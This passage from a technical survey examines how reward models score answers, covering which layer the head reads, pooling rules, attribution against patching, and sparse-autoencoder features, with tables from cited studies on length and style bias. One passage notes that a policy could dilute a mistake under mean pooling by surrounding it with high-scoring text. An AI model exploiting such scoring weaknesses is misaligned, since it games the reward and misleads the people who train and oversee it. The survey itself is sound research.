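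This shows that the coordinates matter for reasoning, but not that they carry a reward signal. Some coordinates of a hidden state have unusually large values, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their selection may overlap with these. At layer 3, selecting coordinates without regard to reward cut accuracy to 48.2%. Reasoning answers are also much longer than factual ones, so small errors have more chance to accumulate.

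The value neurons' predictions may partly reflect question length, so a sparse signal does not necessarily measure quality. Across four models and two benchmarks, the value neurons ranked a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong 67% of the time on average. Ranking questions by length achieved 62%, and did better than the value neurons on both benchmarks for one model.

### When training changes the backbone

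Most reward models do not have frozen backbones, and training can move information to the layer that the head reads. For a linear head, the gradients of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the two final hidden states are

∂L/∂h⁺ = −(1 − σ(r⁺ − r⁻)) w and ∂L/∂h⁻ = (1 − σ(r⁺ − r⁻)) w.

Gradient descent adjusts the backbone to push the chosen answer's state along the head's weight vector w and the rejected answer's state the opposite way. If a middle layer separates the two answers, the layers above it can learn to carry that separation to the top. A head attached at layer 16 would train layers 1 to 16 in the same way. The layer that was best in the original language model may no longer be best after full training.

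*Probing Preference Representations* compared the last layers of reward models with those of language models without reward training. A probe for correctness was 58.8% accurate on the Gemma 2 2B language model and 74.5% accurate on a reward model built from Gemma 2B. Accuracy for verbosity rose from 74.2% to 82.2%. These increases suggest that reward training makes both quality and a surface cue easier to read from the last layer. But several unrelated reward models have identical probe accuracies, including five with exactly 90.9% on complexity, so the probes may simply have predicted the most common label. If they did, the increases show little about what training changed.

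Mukherjee and Sitaram found that training may leave useful information in the hidden states that the score doesn't use. In their tests of reward models with scalar heads, the score had a correlation of only 0.055 with human labels, while the reading from the best layer reached 0.355. A correlation near zero is surprising for models that do well on standard benchmarks, so the size of the gap probably depends on which answers they tested. The comparison also favors the best layer because they could choose it from many. Still, the result shows that full training doesn't guarantee that the last layer is the best place to read preference.

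Training can also make some preferences harder to find in the hidden states. Galatolo and Beloucif examined PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. In pretrained models, the average hidden states of chosen and rejected answers were clearly separated. In versions tuned on more standard preferences, they were much closer together or indistinguishable. If reward training has the same effect, moving the head to another layer may not recover those preferences.

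### Whether another layer would rely less on surface cues

A reward head could be more accurate at a middle layer because it reads quality better there or because it reads cues better. The difference matters in the earlier worked example, where judges chose the better answer in 80% of pairs and the longer one in 70%. The optimal head in that example ranks every pair by length unless the hidden states correctly indicate the better answer in more than 83% of pairs.

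One layer might indicate the better answer correctly in 75% of pairs and another in 90%, while both represent length perfectly.

| Layer's accuracy on quality | Agrees with judges on ordinary pairs | Picks the better answer when lengths match | Picks the better answer when it is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 70% | 75% | 0% |
| 90% | 74% | 90% | 90% |

The difference between the layers is 90 points on pairs where the better answer is shorter. An ordinary test would show a difference of only 4 points, making the choice of layer seem unimportant. A layer that represents length more clearly might also score higher on ordinary pairs while making the head depend more on length.

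No published study appears to have trained reward heads at several layers and tested them on pairs with matched or reversed cues. The closest is Mukherjee and Sitaram's work on LLMBar-adversarial, a benchmark in which the more polished answer is the worse one. Verdicts from their 50 judges were right 45.6% of the time, while probes reached 84.6% accuracy. Always choosing the shorter answer would score about 80%, so they removed the influence of length and eight other surface features. The probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

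The hidden states therefore contain information about quality beyond those nine features. But the probes were trained on LLMBar's own labels, which already reverse the usual cues, and a head trained on ordinary preferences would not have such labels. It is also unclear whether the middle layers were responsible, because the paper reports 58.2% for a partial version of the probe but describes that version as reading only the final layer in one place and only the middle layers in another.

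Work on image classifiers is a better model for the missing experiment. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) froze networks trained on biased data and fitted linear classifiers to their intermediate layers. One dataset contains handwritten digits whose color is correlated with the label in the training data but not in the test data. Even when the classifiers were fitted only on biased images, intermediate layers beat the last layer by 7 points on the digits and by 20 points on a dataset of faces.

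Two details limit what this implies for reward models. Uselis and Oh chose the layer using images without the usual bias, so a developer would need some cue-reversed pairs to choose a layer the same way. The benefit also depended on the architecture. When they fitted the classifiers to unbiased digits, using intermediate layers added 16.8 points in a convolutional network but only 1.1 in a transformer, the architecture that reward models use.

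To test reward models, researchers could train a linear head on each layer of one frozen language model, using the same ordinary preference pairs for every head. They would first put the layers' hidden states on the same scale, so that differences in feature size between layers do not skew the comparison. They would then compare the heads on ordinary pairs, on pairs matched for length, and on pairs in which the better answer is shorter. To measure the effect of tone, they could rewrite each answer in a confident and a hesitant version and compare the scores. They would choose the layer using one set of pairs in which a cue such as length favors the worse answer, and test it on another such set.

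The researchers would then repeat the comparison with full training, attaching the head at several depths and updating every layer below it. Because a head at layer 16 leaves a smaller network to train than a head at layer 32, they should also fit new heads to the middle layers of the fully trained 32-layer model. If those heads handled reversed pairs better than the original head, developers could reduce the model's reliance on cues by changing only where they read the score. If middle layers helped only while the backbone was frozen, developers would have to change the training data or the loss instead.

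## Which tokens the score is read from

Whichever layer a developer chooses, a pooling rule has to reduce that layer's hidden states to the one vector that the head reads, usually by keeping only the last token's. The rule determines which of an answer's mistakes can affect the score, and it may also determine how much the score depends on the answer's length or on a confident closing sentence.

### Five pooling rules

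In the table, h_1 to h_T are the hidden states of the tokens in the text, and z is the pooled vector that the head receives.

| Rule | Pooled vector |
|---|---|
| Last token | z = h_T |
| End of sequence | z = h_(T+1), the state of a special end marker after the text |
| Mean | z = (1/T) Σ h_t |
| Max | z[i] = the largest value of h_t[i] over all tokens t, separately for each entry i |
| Attention | z = Σ β_t h_t, with β_t = exp(a·h_t) / Σ_j exp(a·h_j) |

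Training fits the vector a in attention pooling along with the head. Tokens with a larger a·h_t get more weight, and the weights β_t always add up to 1. If a is zero, every token has weight 1/T and the rule reduces to the mean.

Papers don't always separate the first two rules. Chat formats usually close an answer with an end marker, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* treats that marker as the answer's final token. A "last-token" reward model therefore often reads the hidden state at a marker that is the same for every answer. That state gets all its information about the answer from earlier tokens through attention.

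### How averaging dilutes an error

With a linear head, scoring the average state is the same as averaging the scores of the individual tokens:

w·((1/T) Σ h_t) + b = (1/T) Σ (w·h_t + b).

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses the second form for its probes because it also gives a score for each token.

Suppose one wrong token scores −10 and every other token scores +1. In an answer of 100 tokens, the average score is (99 − 10)/100 = 0.89. In an answer of 400 tokens, it is (399 − 10)/400, or about 0.97. A flawless answer averages 1 at either length, so the penalty for the error shrinks from 0.11 to less than 0.03. Adding the scores instead of averaging them keeps the penalty at 11 points, but a long answer with an error can then outscore a short, flawless one. The flawed 400-token answer scores 389, while a flawless 100-token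 answer scores 100.

Averaging per-token scores doesn't generally favor longer answers, because extra text pulls the average toward its own score. Filler that scores 0.5 per token, for example, would lower the score of a flawless answer. But a policy could reduce a mistake's effect on the average by surrounding the mistake with sound, high-scoring text.

Attention pooling reduces this dilution but doesn't eliminate it. If the wrong token has 99 times the weight of each other token, it gets half the total weight in a 100-token answer, and the score is −4.5. In a 400-token answer, its share falls to 20% and the score rises to −1.2.

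With max pooling, each entry of z can come from a different token, so the head may score a combination of values that no single token had. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of tokens, so the pooled vector can encode length even if no individual state does. For example, if an entry's values were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, its expected maximum would be about 2.5 over 100 tokens and 3.0 over 400.

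The result also depends on which tokens the average includes. The prompt comes first, so its hidden states are the same whichever answer follows. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens that each score 0, and every answer token scores 1. Averaging over the whole conversation gives 0.5 for a 100-token answer and 0.75 for a 300-token answer, although their tokens are equally good. Averaging over the answer alone gives 1 for both. Bajwa and Poesio had a related problem with chat-format markers, which made up 53% of the tokens in one set of training examples and diluted the pooled signal, so they left the markers out.

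### What reaches the last token

Last-token pooling doesn't divide by the number of tokens, but it works only if attention has carried the relevant information to the last token. In the Jane's apples example, the wrong response computes 4.5 and then answers 4. The last token's hidden state can reflect this contradiction only if some layer combines information from the two numbers and the result reaches that token.

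Attention's output at the last token is built from weighted averages of vectors computed from the tokens up to that point. Equal weights would reproduce mean pooling inside the backbone, apart from a linear map, and weights concentrated on suspicious tokens would act like attention pooling. A backbone trained with a last-token head can therefore learn to do much of what the other pooling rules do. A frozen language model has learned to gather whatever helps predict the next token, which may not include the error.

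The score also depends on how the text ends and where the software cuts it. In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained reward models from LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF with a limit of 512 tokens. They got the best results by cutting long conversations from the left, which preserves the answer. Cutting from the right, the error that had spoiled one of Kirin's probe results, gave the lowest accuracy on HH-RLHF. Putting padding (meaningless tokens that bring texts to equal length) on the left instead of the right made little difference on HH-RLHF but clearly lowered accuracy on two other datasets.

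### Comparisons with a trained backbone

Cheng and colleagues also compared four pooling rules in the same setting. The last text token consistently gave the highest accuracy and max pooling the lowest, with the end marker clearly behind the last text token. They attribute the end marker's lower accuracy to LLaMA's pretraining, which did not include such a marker, and to having too little preference data to teach the model to use it. Current chat models see end markers throughout instruction tuning, so this part of the result probably doesn't apply to them.

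*You Only Judge Once* tested five ways to form a pooled vector for each answer in a model that places several candidate answers in one sequence and scores them in a single pass. In the same setup as its comparison of reward heads, with 73,000 training examples, using each answer's last token gave an average accuracy of 64.8%, and averaging its tokens gave 64.6%. Three rules that combined the first and last tokens did slightly worse, with 63.4% for joining the two vectors end to end, 63.3% for adding them and 62.7% for subtracting one from the other.

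A head that receives both vectors joined together could give the first one zero weight and produce the same scores as the last-token head. It has all the same information, so its 1.4-point deficit must come from how training went. The 0.2-point gap between the last token and the mean is too small, compared with that variation, to show that either is better.

Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, let the model mix pooling rules. AdaJudge computes three pooled vectors, using last-token, mean and attention pooling. A small network turns each vector into a score, and a gate combines the three:

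r = π_L s_L + π_M s_M + π_A s_A.

The gate takes the three pooled vectors and the average state of the prompt, and outputs three weights that sum to one. Before pooling, two or three extra transformer blocks process the backbone's hidden states. The researchers trained on about 40,500 human-labeled pairs and compared AdaJudge with single-rule models that had the same backbone and data. The table gives accuracy in percent on two reward-model benchmarks.

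| Backbone | Benchmark | Last token | Mean | AdaJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | RM-Bench | 58.0 | 54.7 | 59.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | JudgeBench | 55.1 | 55.7 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | RM-Bench | 67.6 | 69.4 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | JudgeBench | 62.3 | 64.0 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | RM-Bench | 67.3 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | 63.1 | 63.4 | 66.0 |

AdaJudge beats both fixed rules in every row, but the gate accounts for only part of the gain. Without the extra blocks, mixing the rules brought no consistent gain over plain mean pooling. The mixed Qwen3-4B version scored 69.8% on RM-Bench and 62.6% on JudgeBench, compared with 69.4% and 64.0% for the mean. With the extra blocks, mixing added about a point to attention pooling alone, which scored 69.5% and 65.1%.

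Miao and colleagues' results don't support a fixed rule for each subject. They argue that the last token suits mathematics, where the final answer can be enough to judge the response, and that the mean suits safety, where a violation can occur anywhere. On RM-Bench's safety pairs, the plain Qwen3-4B model did better with the mean (85.8% against 80.8%), but with the extra blocks it did better with the last token (84.7% against 77.0%). Phi-3.5-mini also did better on safety with the last token.

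They also found that the gate gave the last-token score a small average weight in every subject, and concluded that the last token alone is generally not enough. But a score with a small weight can still have a large effect if it varies widely. A weight of 0.1 on a score that varies by 20 points moves the total by 2 points, while 0.6 on a score that varies by 2 points moves it by 1.2. The training loss also penalizes a gate that puts too much weight on one rule, so some of the mixing would occur even if mixing did not help.

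### Comparisons with a frozen network

Pooling can matter much more when the backbone can't adapt to it. In *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on each layer of a version of Llama 2 7B that had no safety training. They combined the outputs into a safety score, which they used for best-of-N selection on four sets of risky prompts. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over two automatic judges.

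| Prompts | No selection | Selected by last-token states | Selected by averaged states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic red-teaming | 44.6 | 27.2 | 45.3 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 27.1 | 17.8 | 19.1 |
| Salad-Bench | 51.8 | 30.6 | 60.4 |
| Real-Toxic-Prompt | 41.2 | 25.9 | 33.4 |

Selection by last-token states reduced harmful output on every set of prompts, according to both judges, while selection by averaged states increased it in three of the eight measurements. Deng and colleagues suspect that averaging brings in too much irrelevant information. But that alone would make the choice nearly random and leave the rate of harmful answers roughly unchanged. The rise on Salad-Bench suggests that the averaged score favored some property that was more common in harmful answers.

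Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) found in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* that taking the mean of the hidden states across tokens worked best. They asked Qwen3-14B, without further training, to imagine the scene in a caption, and recorded the hidden states of the 128 tokens it generated. They measured whether captions with similar hidden states belonged to images that an image model also represents as similar. On this measure, where 1 means perfect agreement, the mean scored 0.411, max pooling 0.351, an average weighted by the model's attention 0.293, and the best single token 0.291.

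Two features of this experiment limit what it implies for reward models. First, the measure scores a vector on how well it captures what a text is about, which two answers to the same prompt usually share. Second, the benefit of averaging appeared when a model processed its own words, whereas a reward model usually reads answers written by another model. Averaging the states of the prompt did not help. When Qwen read text written by a weaker model, OLMo 3, averaging more tokens helped at first and then hurt. But OLMo's averaged states matched the images more closely on Qwen's text than on its own, so reading another model's text doesn't always remove the benefit.

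Averaging over short spans avoids much of the dilution. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the step where an AI agent's failed attempt at a task went wrong. The method averages a frozen model's hidden states within each step, so an error in a short step is averaged with few other tokens, however long the attempt is. Reading only the end of the attempt would work poorly here, because later steps often show the consequences of a mistake more strongly than the step that caused it. With Qwen3.5-9B, the method found the decisive step in 47.6% of the failures in one test set, compared with 39.7% for the best competing method with the same model. The methods differ in much more than pooling, so this gap doesn't measure the benefit of averaging.

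Bajwa and Poesio compared last-token, mean and attention pooling on a frozen Llama 3.1 8B. They probed for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations, and the best pooling rule varied with the behavior and the data. Their training pairs for deception show why the location of the evidence matters. Both texts in a pair contain the same unfinished fact, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", and differ only in an earlier instruction to be honest or deceptive. Every token of the fact can attend to that instruction, so the evidence can spread across the hidden states of all those tokens.

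A mistake in an answer works the same way, but only from the token where it occurs. An error at token 10 of 100 can change 91 hidden states, while an error at token 90 can change only 11. The dilution example assumed that only one token scores badly, but if the backbone carries signs of the error forward, averaging will penalize early mistakes more than late ones. The last token can reflect both early and late mistakes if attention carries the information that far.

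The last token is a reasonable default when the backbone is trained, because no other rule has consistently beaten it in these comparisons and the backbone can learn to move evidence into that token's hidden state. When the backbone is frozen, developers should compare rules on their own task, because a poor choice can be worse than not selecting tokens at all.

### Making scores meaningful before the last token

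Averaging token scores makes sense only if the individual scores are informative. In a reward model trained with a last-token head, the earlier scores usually aren't, because the loss uses only the final one, so switching such a model to mean pooling after training would mostly average noise. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* compared the scores of chosen and rejected answers at their halfway points. Ordinary reward models scored the chosen answer higher 48% to 60% of the time at that point, compared with 84% to 94% of the time at the final token.

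The paper proposes temporally coherent reward modeling, which trains the score after each token to predict the final score. If r_k is the score after token k and r_K is the final score, the method adds weighted versions of two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss:

Σ (r_k − r_K)² and Σ (r_(k−1) − r_k)².

The first penalty pulls every intermediate score toward the final one, and the second pulls each score toward the next. In both, training treats the later score as a fixed target, so the penalties don't directly pull the final score toward the noisy earlier ones.

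Predicting the average minimizes a squared penalty. If half of the training answers with a certain opening end up with a score of 4 and the other half with −2, the best prediction for that opening is 1. An intermediate score is a forecast of how the answer will turn out, based on how answers in the training data usually continue, so it can be low for a sound opening that usually leads to poor answers.

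The table compares ordinary and coherent reward models trained on the same preference data. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Backbone | Final score, ordinary | Final score, coherent | Halfway score, ordinary | Halfway score, coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 | 84.2 | 48.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 | 86.5 | 52.3 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 | 89.7 | 50.4 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 | 90.4 | 52.0 | 74.3 |
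| Qwen3 14B | 93.2 | 93.6 | 60.1 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 | 93.6 | 60.1 | 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 92.5 | 51.1 | 84.7 |

Final accuracy hardly changes, but accuracy at the halfway point rises by 5 to 34 points. The paper's abstract describes a rise from 50% to 88.9%, but the 32-billion-parameter model that reached 88.9% had a baseline of 60.1%. The intermediate scores are only approximate forecasts, since the paper found that their errors still followed a pattern.

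The difference r_k − r_(k−1) measures how much one token changed the forecast. In one example, a response lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but gives 10 where 8 belongs. The coherent model's score drops sharply at the 10 and partly recovers as correct numbers follow, while the ordinary model's score fluctuates throughout. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a mathematical solution, a coherent 8-billion-parameter model scored 44.9 and an implicit reward model of the same size scored 43.2. A model trained on labels for individual steps scored 78.3, but it was also nine times larger.

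Such token-level changes could help researchers look for surface cues. If the score jumps at "I am certain that", the model may be rewarding confident tone. It may also have learned that confident openings usually come before good answers, so researchers would still need to rewrite the sentence and compare the final scores.

### Whether pooling changes the reliance on surface cues

Most of these comparisons can't show whether a pooling rule makes a reward model depend more on cues. Cheng and colleagues and *You Only Judge Once* measured only accuracy for each rule, and Deng and colleagues measured harmful output. Miao and colleagues come closest to testing for cues, because they report RM-Bench results by difficulty level. The longer or more heavily formatted answer is the better one in Easy pairs and the worse one in Hard pairs. A model that ignored style would score about the same on both.

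| Backbone | Last token, Easy | Last token, Hard | Mean, Easy | Mean, Hard | AdaJudge, Easy | AdaJudge, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 79.1 | 34.7 | 79.4 | 29.4 | 92.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.6 | 35.0 | 91.5 | 41.4 | 91.9 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.1 | 34.8 | 86.0 | 43.6 | 93.5 | 43.0 |

Every model scores below 50% on the Hard pairs, so style often outweighs substance under every pooling rule. Switching from last-token to mean pooling narrows the gap between Easy and Hard scores for both Qwen models but widens it for Phi-3.5-mini. The improvement for Qwen3-4B is fragile, because mean pooling scores only 34.8% on the Hard pairs when AdaJudge's extra blocks are added.

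With AdaJudge, Phi-3.5-mini's average accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 58.0% to 59.8%, but its accuracy on the Hard pairs fell from 34.7% to 21.1%. The model apparently came to depend much more on style, which the overall average doesn't show.

None of the reward-model studies here varies the pooling rule while holding length or tone fixed. RM-Bench's Easy and Hard scores combine length with formatting. The mean-pooling models in the table average over both the prompt and the answer, which can make the pooled vector depend on length.

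In a direct test, researchers would train a head for each pooling rule on the same preference pairs, first with the backbone frozen and then with it trained. They would repeat each run from several random starting points. To measure dilution, they could place the same error in otherwise correct answers of 100, 200 and 400 tokens. To separate dilution from position, they could keep the length fixed and move the error from the beginning to the end. They would divide each change in score by the spread of that model's scores, because models score on different scales.

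To test tone, researchers could add the same statement of confidence as either the first or the last sentence of an answer. A mean-pooled head might respond more to the statement when it comes first, because every later hidden state can reflect it, while a last-token head might respond more when it comes last, closest to the state the head reads. If the test confirmed this, the pooling rule would influence where in an answer a policy learns to claim confidence.

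## Tracing the score to layers, components and features

If a reward model gives a high score to a confident wrong answer, researchers may want to know which parts of the network raised the score. The head reads the hidden state at one layer and token, but many earlier blocks contributed to that state. Because the residual stream is a sum and the head is linear, researchers can split the score into one term for each attention or feed-forward block. They can also use sparse autoencoders to split the hidden state into learned features, which may be easier to name than blocks.

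### One term per block

Suppose first that the head reads the residual stream directly. Multiplying the head vector into the sum gives

r = w·h_embed + Σ (w·attn_ℓ + w·mlp_ℓ) + b.

Each term except the constant is a component's attribution. Subtracting the rejected answer's terms from the chosen answer's gives each component's attribution for the difference between their scores.

The final normalization step complicates this. In Llama models, it divides the summed vector by its root mean square, s, and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. The factors can be included in the head vector, giving a new vector w′, but s depends on the whole sum:

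r = w′·h_final / s + b.

The split is still exact for any one answer if every term uses that answer's s. But the terms no longer predict how the score would change if a block were removed. Suppose one block writes (3, 0), another writes (0, 4), and w′ is (1, 0). The root mean square of (3, 4) is 3.54, so the score is 3/3.54 = 0.85, all of it from the first block's term. Without the second block, the root mean square is 2.12 and the score is 1.41. The second block therefore lowers the score by more than half a point, although its own term is zero.

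Nadaf's library, reward-lens, treats the normalization as part of w and reports w·h without the division. Nadaf also describes a test of whether the terms add up to the model's score, but this test could pass only if the terms included the scaling. The published attributions are safest to read as contributions to the sum before normalization.

### Reading the gap at every layer

The first tool in the library applies the final head vector to the last token's hidden state after every layer. It adapts the logit lens, which applies a language model's unembedding matrix to intermediate layers to see which token the model would predict from each. Nadaf took preference pairs from RewardBench and recorded, for each pair, the first layer at which the score gap reached half its final size. The table gives that layer's position as a fraction of the network's depth, with the standard deviation across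 pairs.

| Category | Pairs | Skywork, depth | Skywork, final gap | ArmoRM, depth | ArmoRM, final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 200 | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 200 | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 200 | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 95 | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, half of the gap appears only in the last few of the 32 layers, whatever the category. In ArmoRM it appears earlier, and the depth varies much more between pairs. Nadaf attributes this to ArmoRM's 19 outputs and the gate that combines them. Small gaps may also contribute. Correctness has the earliest and most variable depth, and ArmoRM's average gap for it is only 0.02, so a chance fluctuation of 0.01 in an early layer would count as half of the gap.

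Information may be present well before it affects the reading, because the final head vector can miss a difference that a probe trained on an earlier layer would find. Suppose the gap between two answers' hidden states at layer 16 is (0, 2) and the head vector w is (1, 0), so the reading is 0. If a feed-forward block at layer 30 then adds 2 to the first entry whenever the second is positive, the reading jumps to 2, although layer 16 already separated the answers. The information may also still be at an earlier token, which the head does not read.

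Growth of the residual stream could produce the same pattern. If the norm of the hidden states quadruples between layer 16 and the final layer, a gap proportional to that norm would be a quarter of its final size at layer 16. Nadaf reports that normalizing at every layer hardly changes the measured depths, so growth is probably not the main cause.

### Attribution against patching

For Skywork, the last three or four feed-forward blocks nearly always have the largest attributions. In both models, the final block ranked among the top ten components in at least 192 of 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness.

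Activation patching tests what a block does by intervening on it. Nadaf ran the model on the rejected answer and saved one block's outputs, then ran it on the chosen answer with those outputs swapped in and measured how far the score fell. Repeating this for all 64 blocks takes about half an hour per pair on one A100 processor, and Nadaf did it for only one pair in each of three categories. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three feed-forward blocks had the largest attributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points, but the late feed-forward blocks had almost no patching effect. The largest patching effects were 30.31 and 11.53 points for the first two feed-forward blocks and 6.09 for the first attention block. On the correctness pair, attention blocks in the middle of the network had the largest patching effects.

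The next table gives the rank correlation between the size of each block's attribution and the size of its patching effect. A value of 1 would mean that both methods rank the blocks in the same order.

| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Four of the six correlations are negative, and three of those are significant at the 5% level. Nadaf's caption gives the counts as three and two, which does not match the values listed. The significance applies only to the 64 blocks within one pair, so another pair might not show the same pattern.

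Nadaf's explanation is redundancy. When a late block changes, parallel paths compensate, but nothing downstream can repair damage to an early block. This explanation can't be right for the last feed-forward block, because only the normalization and the head come after it. Replacing that block's output at the last token with its output for the rejected answer should lower the unnormalized score by the block's full attribution, about 5.6 points.

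A simpler explanation is the way the library lines up the two texts. It copies activations by position, so token 80 of one text receives the activation from token 80 of the other. Tokens beyond the end of the shorter text keep their own activations. If the chosen answer is the longer one, its last token therefore stays unpatched. Patching the last feed-forward block then has no effect, because the block's outputs at other tokens never reach the head.

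Patching early blocks has large effects because it replaces a block's output at every token it can line up, which scrambles much of the information about which words the answer contains. Attribution covers only the last token, which in a chat format is usually the same end marker for both answers, so the first feed-forward block writes nearly the same vector there. If patching only made the chosen answer look like the rejected one, the score would fall by about the gap between their scores, which averages 6.4 points for helpfulness. A fall of 30 points therefore suggests that the patch produced a state unlike that of any normal answer.

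Attribution and patching can disagree, as the normalization example shows. But this experiment exaggerates the disagreement because it applies the two methods to different tokens. A fairer comparison would cover hundreds of pairs and either swap outputs only at the last token or use answers of equal length that differ in a few words.

### Adding a concept direction

Another tool measures how the score responds to a chosen property. Nadaf took pairs of texts in which one shows a property, such as agreement, and the other doesn't. Averaging the differences between their hidden states and scaling the result to length one gives a direction v, whose alignment is its cosine with the head vector. Nadaf then added αv to the last token's hidden state, for six values of α between −2 and 2, and fitted a line to the change in score.

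| Concept | Skywork, alignment | Skywork, slope | ArmoRM, alignment | ArmoRM, slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 0.074 | 0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 0.080 | 0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 0.047 | 0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 0.062 | 0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |

Skywork's responses were almost perfectly straight lines, which Nadaf takes as a strong sign that the model represents agreement as a linear direction. But the library adds the direction at the final layer by default, where a straight line is what a linear head has to produce. Apart from the normalization, the score changes by

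α (w·v) = α ‖w‖ × alignment.

The slope should therefore be the alignment times a constant. A random direction would also give a straight line. For Skywork, the ratio of slope to alignment is between 2.82 and 2.95 for all six concepts. ArmoRM's ratios vary more, from 0.05 to 0.10, probably because its alignments use the average of 19 output vectors while its score uses the gate.

Skywork's alignments are far above chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. But confidence and hedging both have clearly positive alignments, even though they are near opposites. The six directions may therefore share a component that has little to do with their names, perhaps because texts that show a property also tend to be longer or more polished than texts that don't.

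Nadaf's bias scan scored pairs of answers meant to differ in only one property. Skywork gave longer answers and more confident answers lower scores on average, although adding the verbosity or confidence direction raises its score. ArmoRM gave the more confident versions higher scores.

The scan is too small to settle the conflict. It used three pairs for length, two each for confidence, formatting and sycophancy, and one for repetition. It reports Cohen's d, the average change in score divided by the standard deviation of the changes, which is unstable with so few pairs. For example, changes of −1.0 and −1.4 give a d of −4.2, but changes of −0.2 and −2.2, which have the same average, give −0.85. The values of −5.82 and −11.92 for sycophancy may therefore mostly reflect how similar the two changes happened to be. The d for repetition is infinite because a single pair has no spread.

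### Splitting a hidden state into features

Blocks are also too coarse to explain what a model rewards. In Skywork, the ten components with the largest attributions are nearly the same for all four categories, with at least nine of ten in common. So if we know only that a late feed-forward block raised the score, we can't tell whether it responded to safety, correctness or length.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate such properties. Its encoder turns a hidden state into a long list of activations, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder adds up one direction for each active feature to rebuild the hidden state:

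h = Σ f_i d_i + c + e.

Here f_i is the activation of feature i, d_i is its direction, c is a constant vector and e is the reconstruction error. Training makes e small while allowing only a few features to be active at once, either by penalizing activations or by keeping only the largest ones. This limit is meant to make each feature respond to one recognizable property.

If h is the vector the head reads, the score becomes

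r = Σ f_i (w·d_i) + w·c + b + w·e.

Each feature contributes its activation times the alignment of its direction with w to the score. For example, a feature for citing sources with an activation of 3 and an alignment of 0.4 would add 1.2, and a feature for apologies with an activation of 2 and an alignment of −0.5 would subtract 1.0. The alignments don't depend on the answer, so researchers could list the features a head rewards most without scoring any text. Nadaf's library can compute this list, but the paper leaves the experiment to future work.

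For features from an earlier layer, w·d_i measures only the effect that passes straight through the residual stream to the head. Later blocks can also read the feature and change their outputs. To measure the full effect, researchers have to remove the feature and run the rest of the network.

Even a small error term may change the score a lot. Suppose a hidden state has length 100 and the autoencoder captures 99% of its squared length. The error then has length 10. If the head vector w has length one, the error changes the score by about 0.16 if it points in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, but by 10 points if it lies along w. An autoencoder trained only to rebuild hidden states is not specifically trained to preserve the direction w.

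In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders trained on the original language model. Replacing one layer's hidden states with the autoencoder's reconstructions, without removing any features, shifted scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points in layers 0 to 9. Above layer 9, the reconstruction error grew by orders of magnitude and the shifts became erratic. Sun, Yu and colleagues suggest that reward training changed the upper layers so much that features from the original model no longer fit them.

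### An early attempt on a 7-billion-parameter model

The 2024 forum post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* studied a reward model built from GPT-J and trained on HH-RLHF. The researchers trained autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on six of the model's layers, between layers 2 and 20. They used gradients on the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps to estimate the effect of removing each feature. They then removed the 300 most promising features one at a time and measured the actual effect.

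Many of the influential features were superficial. Some lowered the score for web addresses, repeated text or the phrase "I don't know". Others raised it for an exchange of thanks or telling users they were right. Removing the "I don't know" feature from one answer raised its score from 4.79 to 6.02.

The researchers also wrote new answers to test what the features meant. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. Removing four related features lowered the score again, but in most versions it stayed above the plain answer's score. Removing the five most influential web-address features didn't close the gap for web addresses either. For repeated text, the researchers found a second feature that responds to punctuation after a repetition. Removing both features closed most of the gap in one example but not on average across several prompts.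 A single property can evidently be spread over several features, so removing only one underestimates its effect. For features that responded to famous names and film titles, the researchers found no edits that changed the score as expected.

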